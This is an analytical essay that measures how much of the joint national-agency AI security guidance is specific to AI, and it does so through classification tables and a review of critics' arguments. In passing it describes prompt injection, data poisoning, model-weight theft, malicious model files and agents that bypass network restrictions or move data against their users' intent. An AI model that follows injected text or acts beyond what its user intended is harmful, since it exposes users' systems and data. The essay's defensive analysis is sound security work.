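# How much of national agency AI security guidance is specific to AI

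## The guidance documents and what "AI-specific" can mean

Since November 2023, the national cyber security agencies of the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and a changing group of other countries have published joint, non-binding guidance on how to build and run AI systems so that attackers cannot steal, corrupt or misuse them. Critics say that most of this guidance is ordinary IT security advice with the word "AI" added. The agencies answer that AI systems are IT systems and need ordinary security first. Others hold that AI has flaws that ordinary security does not address.

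### The documents

The series begins with *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published in November 2023 with partners from sixteen other countries. The guidelines are mainly for "providers", meaning organisations that develop an AI system, or have one developed, and put it into service under their own name. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and other companies contributed.

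*Deploying AI Systems Securely* followed in April 2024, published by the US National Security Agency (NSA) and six other agencies from the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. It is for organisations that use their own premises or a private cloud to run AI systems somebody else built. It expressly excludes organisations that only use AI that others have deployed, so a business whose only AI product is a chatbot subscription falls outside it.

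In May 2025 NSA, CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK issued *AI Data Security*, which covers protecting the data used to train and operate AI systems. According to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems*, the guidance's ten recommendations are primarily for civilian and defence agencies and private operators of critical infrastructure.

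CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) was issued on 3 December 2025 by nine agencies, including the German and Dutch ones. It is for owners and operators of critical infrastructure who want to add AI to their operational technology, the computers that control physical machinery such as a dam or a wastewater plant.

The Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) wrote the guide to AI agents, *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, with five agencies from the other four countries. CISA (2026) announced it on 1 May. It is for government, infrastructure and industry bodies that design, develop, deploy or operate agents.

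The newest document is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*, which NSA (2026) announced on 20 October 2026 and released with CISA, the US standards institute NIST and others. It gives ten practices for organisations that test AI models and need a plan for when an agent does something its user never intended. US agencies now use "super intelligence" where their earlier documents had "artificial intelligence", so the title reflects a change of vocabulary more than of subject.

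None of this guidance is binding. In *Joint Guidance on Deploying AI Systems Securely*, the notice that accompanied the April 2024 guide, CISA "encourages" organisations to apply the advice "as applicable". NSA uses the same verb for the agent guide, as do CISA and its partners for the operational technology guidance. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) describes the ten October practices as voluntary too. The guidance's value therefore depends on its content, and a security team that already follows general advice will look first for the AI-specific part.

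### Models, weights, prompts and agents

The 2023 and 2024 guides use "AI" to mean only machine learning. In an ordinary program, a person writes the rules. For example, an engineer might program a water plant's controller to open a valve above a certain pressure. In machine learning, a developer collects examples and runs a training procedure that adjusts a large set of numbers, called weights, until the outputs fit the examples. The result is a trained model.

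Two facts about weights matter for security. First, they are stored in files, so anyone who copies the files has the model without having paid for the computing power, data and research behind it. This is why NSA and its partners call the weights "a particularly critical component to protect". Second, the files contain no written rules, so when a model misbehaves, an engineer cannot find the faulty instruction and correct it as a programmer would.

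A language model is a trained model that takes in text and produces text in reply. Its input, called the prompt, usually includes the operator's standing instructions as well as the user's question, and may include an email or web page that the system has fetched. CISA and its partners explain that developers usually build in some randomness, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Passing a test once is therefore weaker evidence for a language model than for a conventional program.

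An AI agent is a system in which a language model plans and acts through tools with little human intervention. ASD's ACSC lists external tools, outside data sources, a memory and a planning workflow as components around the model. Someone gives the agent a goal, such as "minimise downtime for this server", and permission to use certain systems. The model picks the steps, and the surrounding software carries them out and returns the results to the model as further text.

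Two kinds of attack on these systems come up throughout the guidance. Data poisoning means corrupting training data or user feedback so that the trained model misbehaves. Prompt injection means placing text in a language model's input that the model follows as an instruction. ASD's ACSC gives the example of a phishing email containing malicious text that leads an email-monitoring agent to download malware.

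### Securing AI and defending against attackers who use it

The same agencies also publish advice about attackers who use AI as a tool. On 30 November 2026 CISA issued an alert about "agentic offensive frameworks", software that uses AI agents to break into networks. *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026) reports that, according to CISA, these frameworks let attackers work faster and hit more organisations but do not change their techniques or the vulnerabilities they target. An earlier example is NCSC NZ's *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action on AI*, a June 2026 statement from the Five Eyes countries on the cyber risk from the most advanced AI models.

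The victim in these cases may own no AI. Advice to such a victim will mostly cover ordinary security, because the system under attack is ordinary. Counting it together with advice on securing AI makes the agencies' guidance look more generic than it is.

Some of the newer guidance can distort the count in the opposite direction, because it covers harm that needs no attacker. The December 2025 guide lists model drift, in which a model loses accuracy as incoming data stop resembling its training data, and the risk that plant operators forget how to run equipment by hand. The October 2026 practices cover agents that bypass network restrictions or move sensitive data when the user didn't intend it. Much of this is specific to AI, or nearly so. But ten years ago a security officer would have treated drift as a quality-control problem, and a tally that includes it will make the guidance look more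 AI-specific than a tally limited to deliberate attacks.

### Threats, assets and measures

Most security recommendations involve an asset, a threat to it and a measure against that threat. Any of the three can be specific to AI, and much of the disagreement over how AI-specific the guidance is comes from people looking at different ones.

A threat, an asset or a protective measure can be specific to AI. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin 2026), a draft that NIST published on 9 November, sorts attacks on machine learning by the stage of the system's life at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. One of these attacks, data poisoning, could not exist without a training stage to corrupt. Weights are the clearest example of an AI-specific asset, and UK NCSC and its partners also list prompts and user feedback among the assets an organisation should track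 and protect. Adversarial training is an AI-specific measure because it hardens a model by training it on hostile inputs, which has no use in conventional software such as a payroll program.

The asset, the threat and the defence are not always all specific to AI. A thief who logs in with a stolen administrator's password and copies a model's weights has committed a familiar crime against a new kind of asset, and familiar access controls are the defence. Data poisoning is a new threat, yet the defences in *AI Data Security* include checksums, digital signatures and encryption. DWT remarks that the guide's practices "are not specific to AI", since they can secure sensitive data in many settings, but adds that the agencies consider them particularly well suited to AI's risks. The guide can reasonably be called generic because of its measures or AI security because of the threats it covers.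 However, the old measures address only part of the new threat. A digital signature shows that nobody has altered a dataset since its owner signed it, but not whether the data was already poisoned.

Taking the measure as the main thing, and then asking what it protects and against what, gives three classes of advice:

- An *ordinary control* is a security measure that would read the same with "software system" in place of "AI system".
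- An *adapted control* is a familiar measure applied to an AI asset or an AI threat, such as encrypting model weights.
- An *AI-only control* is a measure that makes sense only for a trained model, such as testing it with adversarial inputs, which are inputs built to make a model give a wrong or harmful output.

### The substitution test

A substitution test can show whether a recommendation is ordinary, adapted or AI-only. The test is to replace "AI system" with "software system" (or "model" with "program", as the sentence requires) and see whether the advice keeps its meaning and its force. It keeps its meaning if it still describes something a person could do, and its force if the person still has as good a reason to do it. Ordinary advice keeps both, while AI-only advice stops making sense. Adapted advice usually keeps its meaning but loses force, or loses the particular detail that made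 it worth writing down.

Three recommendations from the April 2024 guide show how this works. NSA and its partners tell operators to use phishing-resistant multifactor authentication for access to information and services. This is a login that needs more than a password and that a fake login page cannot capture. The sentence does not mention AI, so there is nothing to replace, and the control is an ordinary one. The agencies tie it to one of the Cybersecurity Performance Goals, a minimum set of protections that CISA and NIST recommend to every organisation.

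The same guide advises operators to limit access to model weights to a small set of privileged users under two-person control, so that nobody can access the weights alone. A company could apply the same rule to ordinary program files, but few would. Requiring two people to be present whenever someone opens an application's files would be expensive and inconvenient, and for most applications the loss of a copy would not justify it. The rule is easier to justify for weights because one set of files carries the value of the whole training effort. This is an adapted control, because organisations have long used two-person rules for cryptographic keys and only the judgement that weights belong in the same category is new.

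The third recommendation is to test a model thoroughly after any modification, with techniques such as adversarial testing. Testing after a change survives the substitution, since every competent software team does it, but adversarial testing does not, so the recommendation counts as AI-only. Adversarial testing searches for inputs that make a model produce wrong or harmful outputs even though the surrounding code works as written. It differs from fuzzing, in which testers feed hostile inputs to ordinary programs, because fuzzing looks for a crash or leak that a programmer can trace to a piece of code and repair, whereas an adversarial input exposes a problem in the model's weights. UK NCSC and its partners also give a reason to repeat the test after modification. They warn that changes to data, models or prompts can change how the system behaves, and they advise treating major updates as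 new versions.

That split points to a weakness of the test: its result depends on how finely one divides the text. "Test after modification" is ordinary, but "test with adversarial inputs after modification" is AI-only, so a count of recommendations will change with the choice of unit. The classification also doesn't show how useful a control is. Multifactor login protects a model's weights from a thief with a stolen password, which adversarial testing doesn't do. Nor does the test show whether a control works. The April 2024 advice to validate and sanitise input reads like advice for any website, but the agencies offer it against prompt injection, among other things, and rewording the advice can't settle whether this established measure works against that newer attack.

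A recommendation from 2023 is harder to classify. The UK NCSC and its partners tell providers to scan and isolate third-party models and weights when importing them, and to treat them as "untrusted third-party code". Weights are numbers, but some file formats also store instructions for rebuilding the model, which the computer runs when it loads the file. The guidelines cite a published demonstration in which a malicious layer, hidden in a model made for the machine-learning library TensorFlow, lets an attacker run code on the machine that loads it.

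After the substitution, the advice becomes "isolate untrusted third-party code before you run it", which any security engineer would have accepted decades ago. The attack and the remedy are ordinary too. Formats that hold only numbers, such as safetensors, largely remove the danger, so the flaw is in how people package models, not in how models learn. These points support calling the advice an ordinary control, but the engineer has to know that a file of weights can be a program, and someone new to AI would probably take it for data. The recommendation supplies that knowledge, and the substitution deletes it. The advice is therefore best classed as an adapted control: a familiar measure, applied to an AI asset, that a competent person could easily miss without being told. Isolation keeps a malicious file from taking over the machine that loads it, but a model trained on poisoned data can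 load cleanly, pass a scan for malicious code and still misbehave in use.

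## The view that the guidance restates ordinary IT security

Within days of the guidelines' release in November 2023, reviewers were describing them as familiar. *New AI Guidelines Focus on Safety and Security of Models, Data*, published on the security company Duo's news site Decipher, found mostly typical advice for secure application design and development, "but with some AI-specific additions". The Journal of Cyber Policy's *UK's NCSC Publishes "The Guidelines for Secure AI System Development"* called some of the material, such as securing the infrastructure that hosts AI, "pretty basic, but still important", but also found useful insights on data poisoning. AppleInsider's *New multi-national AI security guidelines are toothless and weak* described the guidelines as common-sense recommendations that lacked firm action points and that developers already keen on security would probably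 ignore.

These quick reactions did not compare the guidelines with an older text. Chris Hughes, chief security adviser at the software security company Endor Labs, came closer in Resilient Cyber's *CISA and NCSC's Take on Secure AI Development*, which goes through the guidelines item by item. He noted that asset tracking has been on the CIS Critical Security Controls, a widely used list of security priorities, for years. He traced the split of duties between provider and user to cloud computing, and the advice on restricting access and separating environments to "zero trust", the practice of checking every request instead of trusting whatever is already inside the network. Dark Reading's *CISA, NCSC Offer a Road Map, Not Rules* quotes him as saying that the document is "not looking to recreate the wheel". Hughes liked the guidelines and was also a fellow at CISA, so he had no obvious motive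 to belittle them.

Critics who say the guidance restates ordinary IT security have to show that this does harm, because unoriginal advice is not a fault in itself. Their full argument has three premises: general frameworks already contain the advice, relabelling it adds no protection, and readers can mistake the relabelled advice for an answer to AI risks that it does not address.

### General frameworks already contain the advice

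The agencies themselves present much of their guidance as close to ordinary security practice. The UK NCSC and its partners describe their 2023 guidelines as "aligned closely" to NCSC's earlier development guidance and to NIST's Secure Software Development Framework, a general set of secure software practices. They give two ways to protect a model from theft, one of which is to implement "standard cyber security best practices". They ask organisations to hold AI suppliers to the standards those organisations apply to other software. They also tell providers to manage technical debt, the later work that engineering shortcuts create, "as with any software system", though they warn that it is likely to be higher for AI.

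General frameworks are also very large. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) describes NIST's SP 800-53 as probably the most comprehensive catalogue in cyber security, with over 1,000 controls in 20 families such as training, incident response and supply chain risk management. Almost any recommendation about AI will resemble something in a list that long. Such a resemblance is only weak support for the critics, because a shared heading like "supply chain risk management" doesn't show that the older control would lead anyone to ask where a model's training data came from. The paper recommends using SP 800-53 for system cyber security and calls for a separate catalogue of safety and security controls for the most advanced models.

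The bluntest statement of the premise is in techUK's *Call for views on the Cyber Security of AI* (2024), which reports the view that the overlap between secure AI and secure software "is total", since creating and deploying AI is creating and deploying software. techUK, a trade association with more than 1,000 member companies, was responding to the UK government's *A call for views on the cyber security of AI* (2024), which proposed a voluntary code of practice. Seven of the draft code's twelve principles had the same headings as items in the 2023 joint guidelines, including "Secure your infrastructure" and "Secure your supply chain", so objections to the draft largely apply to the guidelines too.

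techUK backs this up with particular provisions. It classes one infrastructure provision as a generic operational requirement, "not a development, nor an AI-specific, one". It says that the provision on incident management plans, and another on the supply chain, amplify principles that apply to all software. Most of its members wanted the government to start by encouraging firms to apply existing standards to AI. The government could then look for the places where AI needs something more, and add those controls to the existing standards through their normal maintenance.

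By "total", techUK means that every control for software also applies to AI. This leaves room for controls that apply only to AI, and the same paragraph of techUK's response accepts that there are "specific additional AI risks and controls". techUK also says that the government's separate code for software vendors should in effect be a subset of the AI code. If so, a complete AI code would contain every ordinary software control, and most of its text would cover ordinary security. techUK objects that the two codes state the shared part in different words and under different principles, so a company has to work out how they fit together. The agencies would accept that software controls apply to AI, since they hold that AI systems are software and that AI security is part of cyber security. A heading in the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026)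 uses the phrase "part of cyber security".

### Relabelling the advice adds no protection

Guidance that tells companies to use multifactor login and keep backups for AI changes nothing at a company with a good security programme, which already does both. Nor does it bring new money or staff to a company with a poor programme, which has had the same advice for years without following it. Hughes makes the first point in TechFinitive's *NCSC AI development guidelines fall short, security experts say*, where he says that the 2023 guidelines are not very helpful for organisations "that already have decent security". A reviewer in the Journal of Cyber Policy makes a point close to the second, describing "well-trodden best practices that people don't always follow" and expecting uneven adherence here too.

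Duplication also creates extra work. techUK warns that companies would have to reconcile the AI code with standards their customers already require, such as ISO/IEC 27001, the main international standard for managing information security. It adds that inconsistent national codes divide a scarce pool of skilled people. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Preparing Defenders of AI Systems* (2025) makes a similar complaint about AI security frameworks in general, saying that where they overlap, teams spend time reconciling terminology instead of building defences. The coalition is an industry project, and the paper's contributors work for companies including Google, Cisco, Amazon and Trend Micro.

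However, the familiar advice is new to some readers. A data science team may run a model on its own servers without thinking of itself as an IT operation, and it is unlikely to have opened SP 800-53. Such a team reads the guidance because it is labelled as being about AI. Hughes allows for this when he calls the guidelines useful to organisations that haven't started with AI and don't know where to begin. NSA and its partners also had such teams in mind in April 2024, when they first recommended that a group outside IT deploying an AI system work with the IT department. Neither the critics nor the agencies have offered figures on how many such teams read the guidance and changed anything.

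The UK government's *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025) provides some evidence of how common the critics' view is. Of the 116 respondents to the main question, 80% supported the plan for a voluntary code followed by a global standard, and 11% opposed it. Opponents who gave reasons often said that no new standard is needed, but others had nearly the opposite complaint and wanted security requirements made mandatory at once. The 80% figure doesn't show whether respondents thought the principles were specific to AI, because the question was only about the two-part plan.

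The changes the government made afterwards are better evidence. It reported that the principles were now "more contextualised to AI security risk", particularly where they referred to software requirements. It narrowed one infrastructure provision to the AI ecosystem and added a line to another explaining its importance for specific AI risks. It replaced "segregated environments" with "dedicated environments" and explained why AI needs them. It also noted that recording changes to a system's prompts and configuration matters because of data poisoning. By making these edits, the government accepted that parts of the draft had been too generic. The edits also show that a drafter can adapt an ordinary control to AI by adding an AI-related reason for it, without changing the control itself. That reason can change which systems a team protects first, though someone could still regard the edit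 as mere relabelling.

### The advice can pass for an answer to AI risks

This is the most serious of the three charges because misleading guidance can leave a system exposed, rather than just wasting time as redundant guidance does. A manager who works through a long government checklist titled "AI security" may reasonably conclude that it covers the AI risks.

The Coalition for Secure AI argues that current AI security frameworks rest on traditional software security and therefore miss three things. First, some behaviours of AI systems appear only in use, so nobody can predict them by inspecting the system beforehand. Second, models treat untrusted input as both data and instruction. Third, ordinary versioning fails because a model's outputs also vary with random settings and conversation history. The coalition reviewed frameworks from NIST, CISA, the research organisation MITRE and others,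 but not the joint guidance as such. Some of its contributors work for companies that sell security products, and the coalition writes that enterprises "urgently need" such products for AI.

The coalition says that CISA's Zero Trust Maturity Model, which sets out stages by which an organisation can adopt zero trust, explicitly leaves out recommendations on integrating AI. It can help secure access to an AI system, but it doesn't explain how to apply zero trust to the AI model's own behaviour. NSA and its partners nevertheless cite it in their April 2024 joint guide, which tells operators to apply zero trust frameworks "to manage risks to and from the AI system". An operator who followed the reference would find sound advice about users, devices and networks, but little about risks from the AI system.

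Incident response is another example. The April 2024 guide recommends having a way to block suspicious users immediately, or to disconnect all inbound connections to the models in a major incident. The coalition points out that a team can't contain an attack made of ordinary language by isolating an infected computer or blocking an address. It recommends limiting access to the affected model, filtering its outputs for sensitive data, and keeping the prompts and replies for investigators. Disconnecting everything would also stop such an attack, but it would take the service down. Blocking a user wouldn't help if the hostile text were in a document uploaded by an honest user.

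The false reassurance could acquire legal weight. Davis Wright Tremaine's *CISA, UK NCSC, and 17 Other Countries Issue Landmark Joint Guidelines* (2023) says regulators may look to the 2023 guidelines for a baseline of "reasonable or appropriate" security for AI. A company could then meet the baseline mainly through ordinary controls and argue that it had done enough. The law firm made this forecast a few weeks after the guidelines were published and cited no case in which a regulator had used them this way.

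Some complaints of this kind overstate what the guidance leaves out. The 2023 guidelines from UK NCSC and its partners address interpretability, meaning an account of how and why a model reaches its outputs. They list the ability to "interpret and explain" outputs among the things to consider when choosing a model, and add that simpler, more transparent models may have advantages. Chaitanya Belwal of the security firm Tanium, quoted by the software security company ReversingLabs, said that the guidelines should have addressed interpretability. Belwal could fairly call their coverage of it thin.

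The charge of false reassurance is also hard to reconcile with the claim that AI security is just software security. If the overlap is nearly complete, as techUK says, ordinary controls leave few risks uncovered and few people will be misled. If the coalition is right that AI breaks basic assumptions of software security, the agencies should publish more AI-specific guidance instead of folding it into general standards. Both sets of critics call the existing documents too generic, but they want opposite remedies. A critic can hold all three premises only by taking the middle position that AI brings a limited set of new risks, that the agencies have said little about them, and that the rest of the guidance repeats advice available elsewhere. Counting how much of the guidance is specific to AI can test this position.

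### Sorting the April 2024 recommendations

*Deploying AI Systems Securely* suits such a test because it consists mostly of short bulleted recommendations. Duo presented it much as its earlier article had presented the 2023 guidelines, as a call to apply existing best practices, such as encryption and multifactor login, where an organisation runs its AI. The classification below is original and does not come from the agencies or their reviewers. Anyone with the guide can repeat it by following these steps:

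1. Count each top-level bullet under a topic heading as one recommendation, together with its examples and sub-points. Leave out the introduction and the closing summary.
2. Apply the substitution test to every measure in the recommendation.
3. If any measure in the recommendation stops making sense, because it can be applied only to a trained model, class the whole recommendation as AI-only.
4. If every measure still makes sense, but the recommendation has lost an AI asset or an AI attack that supplied much of the reason for it, class it as adapted.
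5. Class the rest as ordinary.

The rule favours the agencies, because a single AI-specific measure is enough to raise the classification of an otherwise routine recommendation. It gives 41 recommendations, including a paragraph on staff training that has no bullet and the advice to distinguish users from administrators, which could also be read as a sub-point of the item above it. Leaving both out gives 39 but hardly affects the result, because both are ordinary security advice.

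| Class | Number | Share | Examples | Borderline cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25 | 61% | Phishing-resistant login; hardware patches; backups that nobody can alter | Version control for models and data; checking external models' supply chains |
| Adapted | 14 | 34% | Two-person control over model weights; alerts for repeated probing of a model | Inspecting imported models; vetting sources of training data |
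| AI-only | 2 | 5% | Adversarial testing after a model is modified | Watching for data drift |

Five of the fourteen adapted recommendations are meant to keep the weights secret: two-person control, encryption, limits on what interfaces return, hardware protection and isolated storage. Four apply familiar checks to model files and versions: verifying file signatures, archiving an encrypted copy of each release, inspecting imported models in a separate environment, and evaluating new versions before they go live. Four more address attacks through the model's data or inputs: vetting training data sources, sanitising input, monitoring for attempts to extract data from the model, and setting alerts for "oracle-style" attacks, in which someone queries a model repeatedly and uses the answers to learn how to fool it. The last is to permanently delete leftover training models and encryption keys.

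The AI-only class has just two members, adversarial testing and the advice to watch for data drift. The drift advice is the second half of a recommendation on logging and monitoring, and the first half would apply to any server.

A stricter reader could move several items towards the ordinary end. The advice to validate and sanitise input counts as adapted only because it mentions prompt injection. The same reader could say that every careful company verifies file signatures, keeps protected copies of its releases, inspects imported software, tests new versions and deletes what it no longer needs. The second row of the table below shows the result of making those six changes and treating drift as one more thing to monitor.

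A more generous reader would say that the advice to put datasets and weights under version control adds something, because software teams habitually do this for code but may leave datasets and weights on a shared drive. Similar arguments apply to checking the supply chain of external models, scanning models for tampering, logging a model's intermediate states and monitoring its architecture for changes. This reader might also hold that four adapted measures make sense only for a trained model: vetting its training data, watching for attempts to extract data from it, setting alerts for oracle-style attacks, and checking that a new version's accuracy is within acceptable limits. The third row shows the result.

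| Reading | Ordinary | Adapted | AI-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule as stated | 25 | 14 | 2 |
| Strict | 31 | 9 | 1 |
| Generous | 20 | 15 | 6 |

Ordinary recommendations make up between 49% and 76% of the guide. The critics' claim that most of it is ordinary holds on two of the three readings and narrowly fails on the generous one. On any reading, at most six of the 41 measures are AI-only. But about a third of the guide consists of adapted measures, such as the two-person rule for model weights, and the phrase "ordinary IT security with the word AI added" doesn't describe these well.

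The guide's summary supports the critics more than its body does. NSA and its partners end with eight measures that they call particularly important, including hardening the IT environment, enforcing access controls, reviewing the source of models and logging activity to catch insiders. By the same rule, seven of the eight are ordinary, and the exception is limiting access to the model weights. The list would suit almost any important software, and it doesn't mention adversarial testing, prompt injection or data poisoning by name.

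### The tags to general security goals

The April 2024 guide also contains evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's classification. The agencies tagged many of its recommendations with the number of a Cybersecurity Performance Goal. CISA's *Cybersecurity Performance Goals* describes these goals as the most important security outcomes, with associated actions, "that apply to all sectors". In tagging a recommendation, the agencies themselves therefore matched it to something they already ask of every sector.

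Sixteen of the 41 recommendations (39%) cite at least one goal, and together they cite fourteen different goals, on subjects such as network segmentation, log collection, backups and basic training. One of the sixteen cites its goals in the running text instead of in brackets. The count excludes a further goal that appears only in an introductory paragraph, beside the advice that one person should be accountable for both AI security and the organisation's general security.

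Of the sixteen tagged recommendations, eleven are ordinary by the rule above, four are adapted and one is AI-only. The placement of the tags makes the five exceptions less surprising. In the recommendations on monitoring and training data, the general baseline covers the familiar part but not the AI-specific part. The monitoring tag comes after the sentence about detecting abnormal behaviour and before the one about data drift. The two goals cited in the training data recommendation concern what a contract should require of outside suppliers, while the advice to keep a catalogue of trusted sources to guard against poisoning has no goal attached.

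A missing tag is a poor sign that a recommendation is specific to AI. None of the eight recommendations under the heading "Validate the AI system before and during use" has a tag, and that group includes adversarial testing and the inspection of imported models. But 14 of the 25 ordinary recommendations have no tag either, including those on hardware patches and on hiring outside experts to attempt a break-in. The 39% is therefore better read as a minimum for the guide's overlap with general advice. The figure also refers to an older edition of the goals, since CISA's *Cybersecurity Performance Goals 2.0 for Critical Infrastructure* (2025) announced a revised set in December 2025.

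### What the count leaves open

A count gives every recommendation the same weight, although attackers don't target every weakness equally. The guide mentions data poisoning, prompt injection and model inversion (reconstructing training data from a model's outputs) once each. For a company whose chatbot reads messages from strangers, the one sentence on hostile input may matter more than ten on passwords and backups. For a laboratory that keeps valuable model weights on its own servers, the advice on passwords and backups could matter more. The guide mentions adversarial testing without giving a procedure, so that sentence might be the most useful in the guide for a team that already knows how to run such tests, but almost useless for one that doesn't.

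The small number of AI-only measures also reflects the document's subject. NSA and its partners expanded only the deployment and operation parts of the 2023 guidelines, and they refer readers to the earlier document for design and development. An operator that buys a model usually can't choose its training data or retrain it to resist hostile inputs. The developer makes those decisions. In the 2023 guidelines, UK NCSC and its partners tell developers to consider adversarial training and techniques that protect the privacy of training data, and they suggest looking for inputs built to exploit the way a system crops or resizes images. The 2023 guidelines also contain a good deal of ordinary advice on suppliers, documentation and updates, so a count of their measures could find either that most are specific to AI or that most are not.

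Even within the April 2024 guide, the share of advice that is ordinary IT security depends heavily on which part is counted. In the part on securing the deployment environment, which covers the servers and networks around the model, thirteen of the sixteen recommendations (81%) are ordinary. In the next part, on protecting the AI system itself, seven of sixteen (44%) are.

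## The view that AI security should be mostly ordinary security

The agencies fill their AI guidance with ordinary controls because they think AI security consists mostly of such controls. They argue this most directly in the May 2026 agent guide, under the heading "AI security as part of cyber security". There the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advise organisations to deal with AI within their existing cyber security frameworks, "rather than treating it as a separate or standalone discipline".

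The agencies reason that an AI system is an IT system, because it runs on software and hardware, communicates over networks and exchanges data with other digital services. It therefore faces many of the same threats as other IT systems. The agencies say existing frameworks contain proven principles for handling those threats, such as Secure by Design (building security into a product from the start), defence in depth (overlapping layers of protection), identity and access management, continuous monitoring and incident response. An organisation that includes AI in its existing framework can apply all of these to it and make one risk assessment instead of two. The agencies consider this especially important for AI agents, whose autonomy and complexity can "amplify conventional cyber risks".

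An appendix to the guide lists eighteen security measures for an organisation to consider before it introduces agents, including strong authentication, credentials that expire when a job ends, and a tested incident response plan. Seventeen of them would read the same for any software. The exception is designing the system so that people can detect signs of deception.

### Testing the premises

AI systems are, in practice, IT systems. A model runs on a server that needs patches, and its administrators have passwords that a thief can steal. In April 2024, NSA and its partners described models themselves as software, which can have vulnerabilities or contain malicious code like other software. That description fits a model file, which may run hidden code when somebody loads it. It is less helpful for behaviour the model has learned, because patching the server or the machine-learning library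 does not change the weights.

The premise that AI systems face many of the same threats as other systems is also true. It implies that existing frameworks should handle many of the threats to AI, but it doesn't show whether they handle the rest. Similarly, a hospital needs fire doors like any other building, but it also needs infection control, which the fire code doesn't cover.

The agencies also claim that the distinction between AI and non-AI security risks "increasingly disappears" as organisations build AI into their business. Elsewhere in the guide they explain that information flows constantly between AI and non-AI systems, which makes the AI-related risks hard to isolate. Their example of an email-monitoring agent that downloads malware illustrates this. An email filter, antivirus software or a rule against downloads might each stop the attack, and none of these defences requires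 knowledge of language models. But the agent followed the email's instructions because of how its model treats text, and correcting that takes different skills from configuring a filter. The two kinds of weakness are therefore still distinct, even when one attack involves both.

So the fact that AI systems are IT systems doesn't show that existing frameworks suffice, and the agencies don't consistently argue that it does. One page before the passage on integration, they tell organisations to strengthen "both established cyber security controls and AI-specific security practices". They also acknowledge that security tools for agents have gaps, that the relevant standards are immature, and that governance designed for people does not always work for agents. Near the end, they call traditional component-by-component analysis "insufficient" because risks often come from interactions between parts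 that have no flaw of their own.

The passage is easier to defend if it means that the department responsible for the rest of security should also be responsible for AI security, using the same risk register and procedures. That reading doesn't settle how much those procedures have to change.

### NIST's list of what AI changes

NIST is trying to answer that question item by item. Its voluntary Cybersecurity Framework, written for organisations of any kind, contains 106 outcomes under six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. An outcome describes a result, such as "Backups of data are created, protected, maintained, and tested", and leaves the method open. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) goes through the outcomes and notes what, if anything, AI changes about each. It assumes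 that the organisation already has a cyber security programme.

The draft has separate columns for securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. Where the authors find nothing unique to one of these subjects, they write "standard cybersecurity practices apply", meaning that the existing programme is sufficient. They also rate each outcome's priority as high, moderate or foundational, and warn that foundational does not mean low.

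The table below gives a hand count of the column on securing AI systems, for the 74 outcomes under govern, identify and protect. It omits the other three functions, so the proportions for the whole framework may differ. An outcome counts as unchanged if its entry in that column contains the phrase about standard practices.

| Priority | AI-specific consideration | Unchanged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
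| High | 17 | 2 | 19 |
| Moderate | 17 | 7 | 24 |
| Foundational | 3 | 28 | 31 |
| All | 37 | 37 | 74 |

The even split depends on how some borderline outcomes are classified. For three of the 37 AI-specific outcomes, the authors say little more than that AI changes quickly and so needs more frequent updates. For a fourth, on supply chains, they write that the practices stay the same but that data deserves as much care as software. Counting these four as unchanged would raise that group to 41, or 55%. But fourteen of the outcomes already in the unchanged group have a remark about AI in another column, for general considerations. Removing those would instead reduce the group to 23, or 31%.

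The table is good evidence for the agencies' view that a security programme is the right starting point, since between a third and a half of its outcomes need no AI-specific addition. It gives little reason to think the programme is enough, because seventeen of the nineteen outcomes that the authors consider most urgent for securing AI do have an AI-specific addition. That may be partly because drafters who think AI changes an outcome tend to rank it higher. The authors describe setting the considerations and priorities as "a subjective exercise" based on expertise and observations in the field.

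The draft also allows a closer test of three principles that the agencies say existing frameworks supply. For identity and access management, Megas and colleagues leave four of six outcomes unchanged, including authentication and physical access. But they add that AI systems may need their own identities, so that an organisation can trace an action to the system that took it, and may also need new policies on permissions. For monitoring, they call for new ways to track what AI does, because it can write and run its own code. For incident response, they list cutting the model's access to data, tools or networks, finding the problem in the logs, and restoring a stable earlier model, possibly along with an earlier dataset. In each case the existing framework provides a suitable heading and part of the method, but a team would still have to learn the rest of the method.

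Data protection shows why some outcomes change and others don't. For stored data, the authors name AI-specific dangers such as poisoning but conclude that the usual remedies apply, including encryption and backups. For data in use, they compare two services that look up information. One sends queries to a conventional database, so its designers can tightly control which records it fetches and shares. The other uses AI to find material by meaning, which makes it harder to control what it shares, even with encrypted disks and careful logins.

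Recovery can be harder too. An organisation that discovers a fault in a conventional program can often return to an earlier version while a programmer writes a patch. Megas and colleagues point out that a weakness in a model, such as susceptibility to hostile inputs, may also exist in earlier versions, so restoring one may not remove it. They add that building a new model without the weakness may be difficult.

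### Attackers who use AI

The agencies take a similar view of attackers who use AI as a tool. In its November 2026 alert, CISA treated them as a faster version of a familiar threat. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security, whom Zurier interviewed about the alert, agreed, saying attackers still target exposed services, unpatched systems and accounts with too many privileges. He praised CISA for concentrating on fundamentals such as phishing-resistant login.

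NIST's draft shows a similar pattern. In the column on AI-enabled attacks, 52 of the same 74 outcomes (70%) are unchanged, compared with 37 (50%) in the column on securing AI systems. Many of the additions concern speed and scale, such as finding and fixing vulnerabilities sooner than existing policy requires.

Defending against attackers who use AI is a different problem from securing an AI system. A patch closes a hole in a web server whether a person or an agent found it. If the target is a language model, the weakness may be in the weights, and an attacker may be able to exploit it with just a well-chosen sentence. Even if CISA is right that ordinary controls are the main answer to attackers who use AI, it doesn't follow that they are the main answer to attacks on AI.

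### What integration can hide

The main objection to covering AI in general frameworks is that the teams who use them can miss what is new. A team that has run backups and security tests for years will recognise those entries, see that it already complies and move on.

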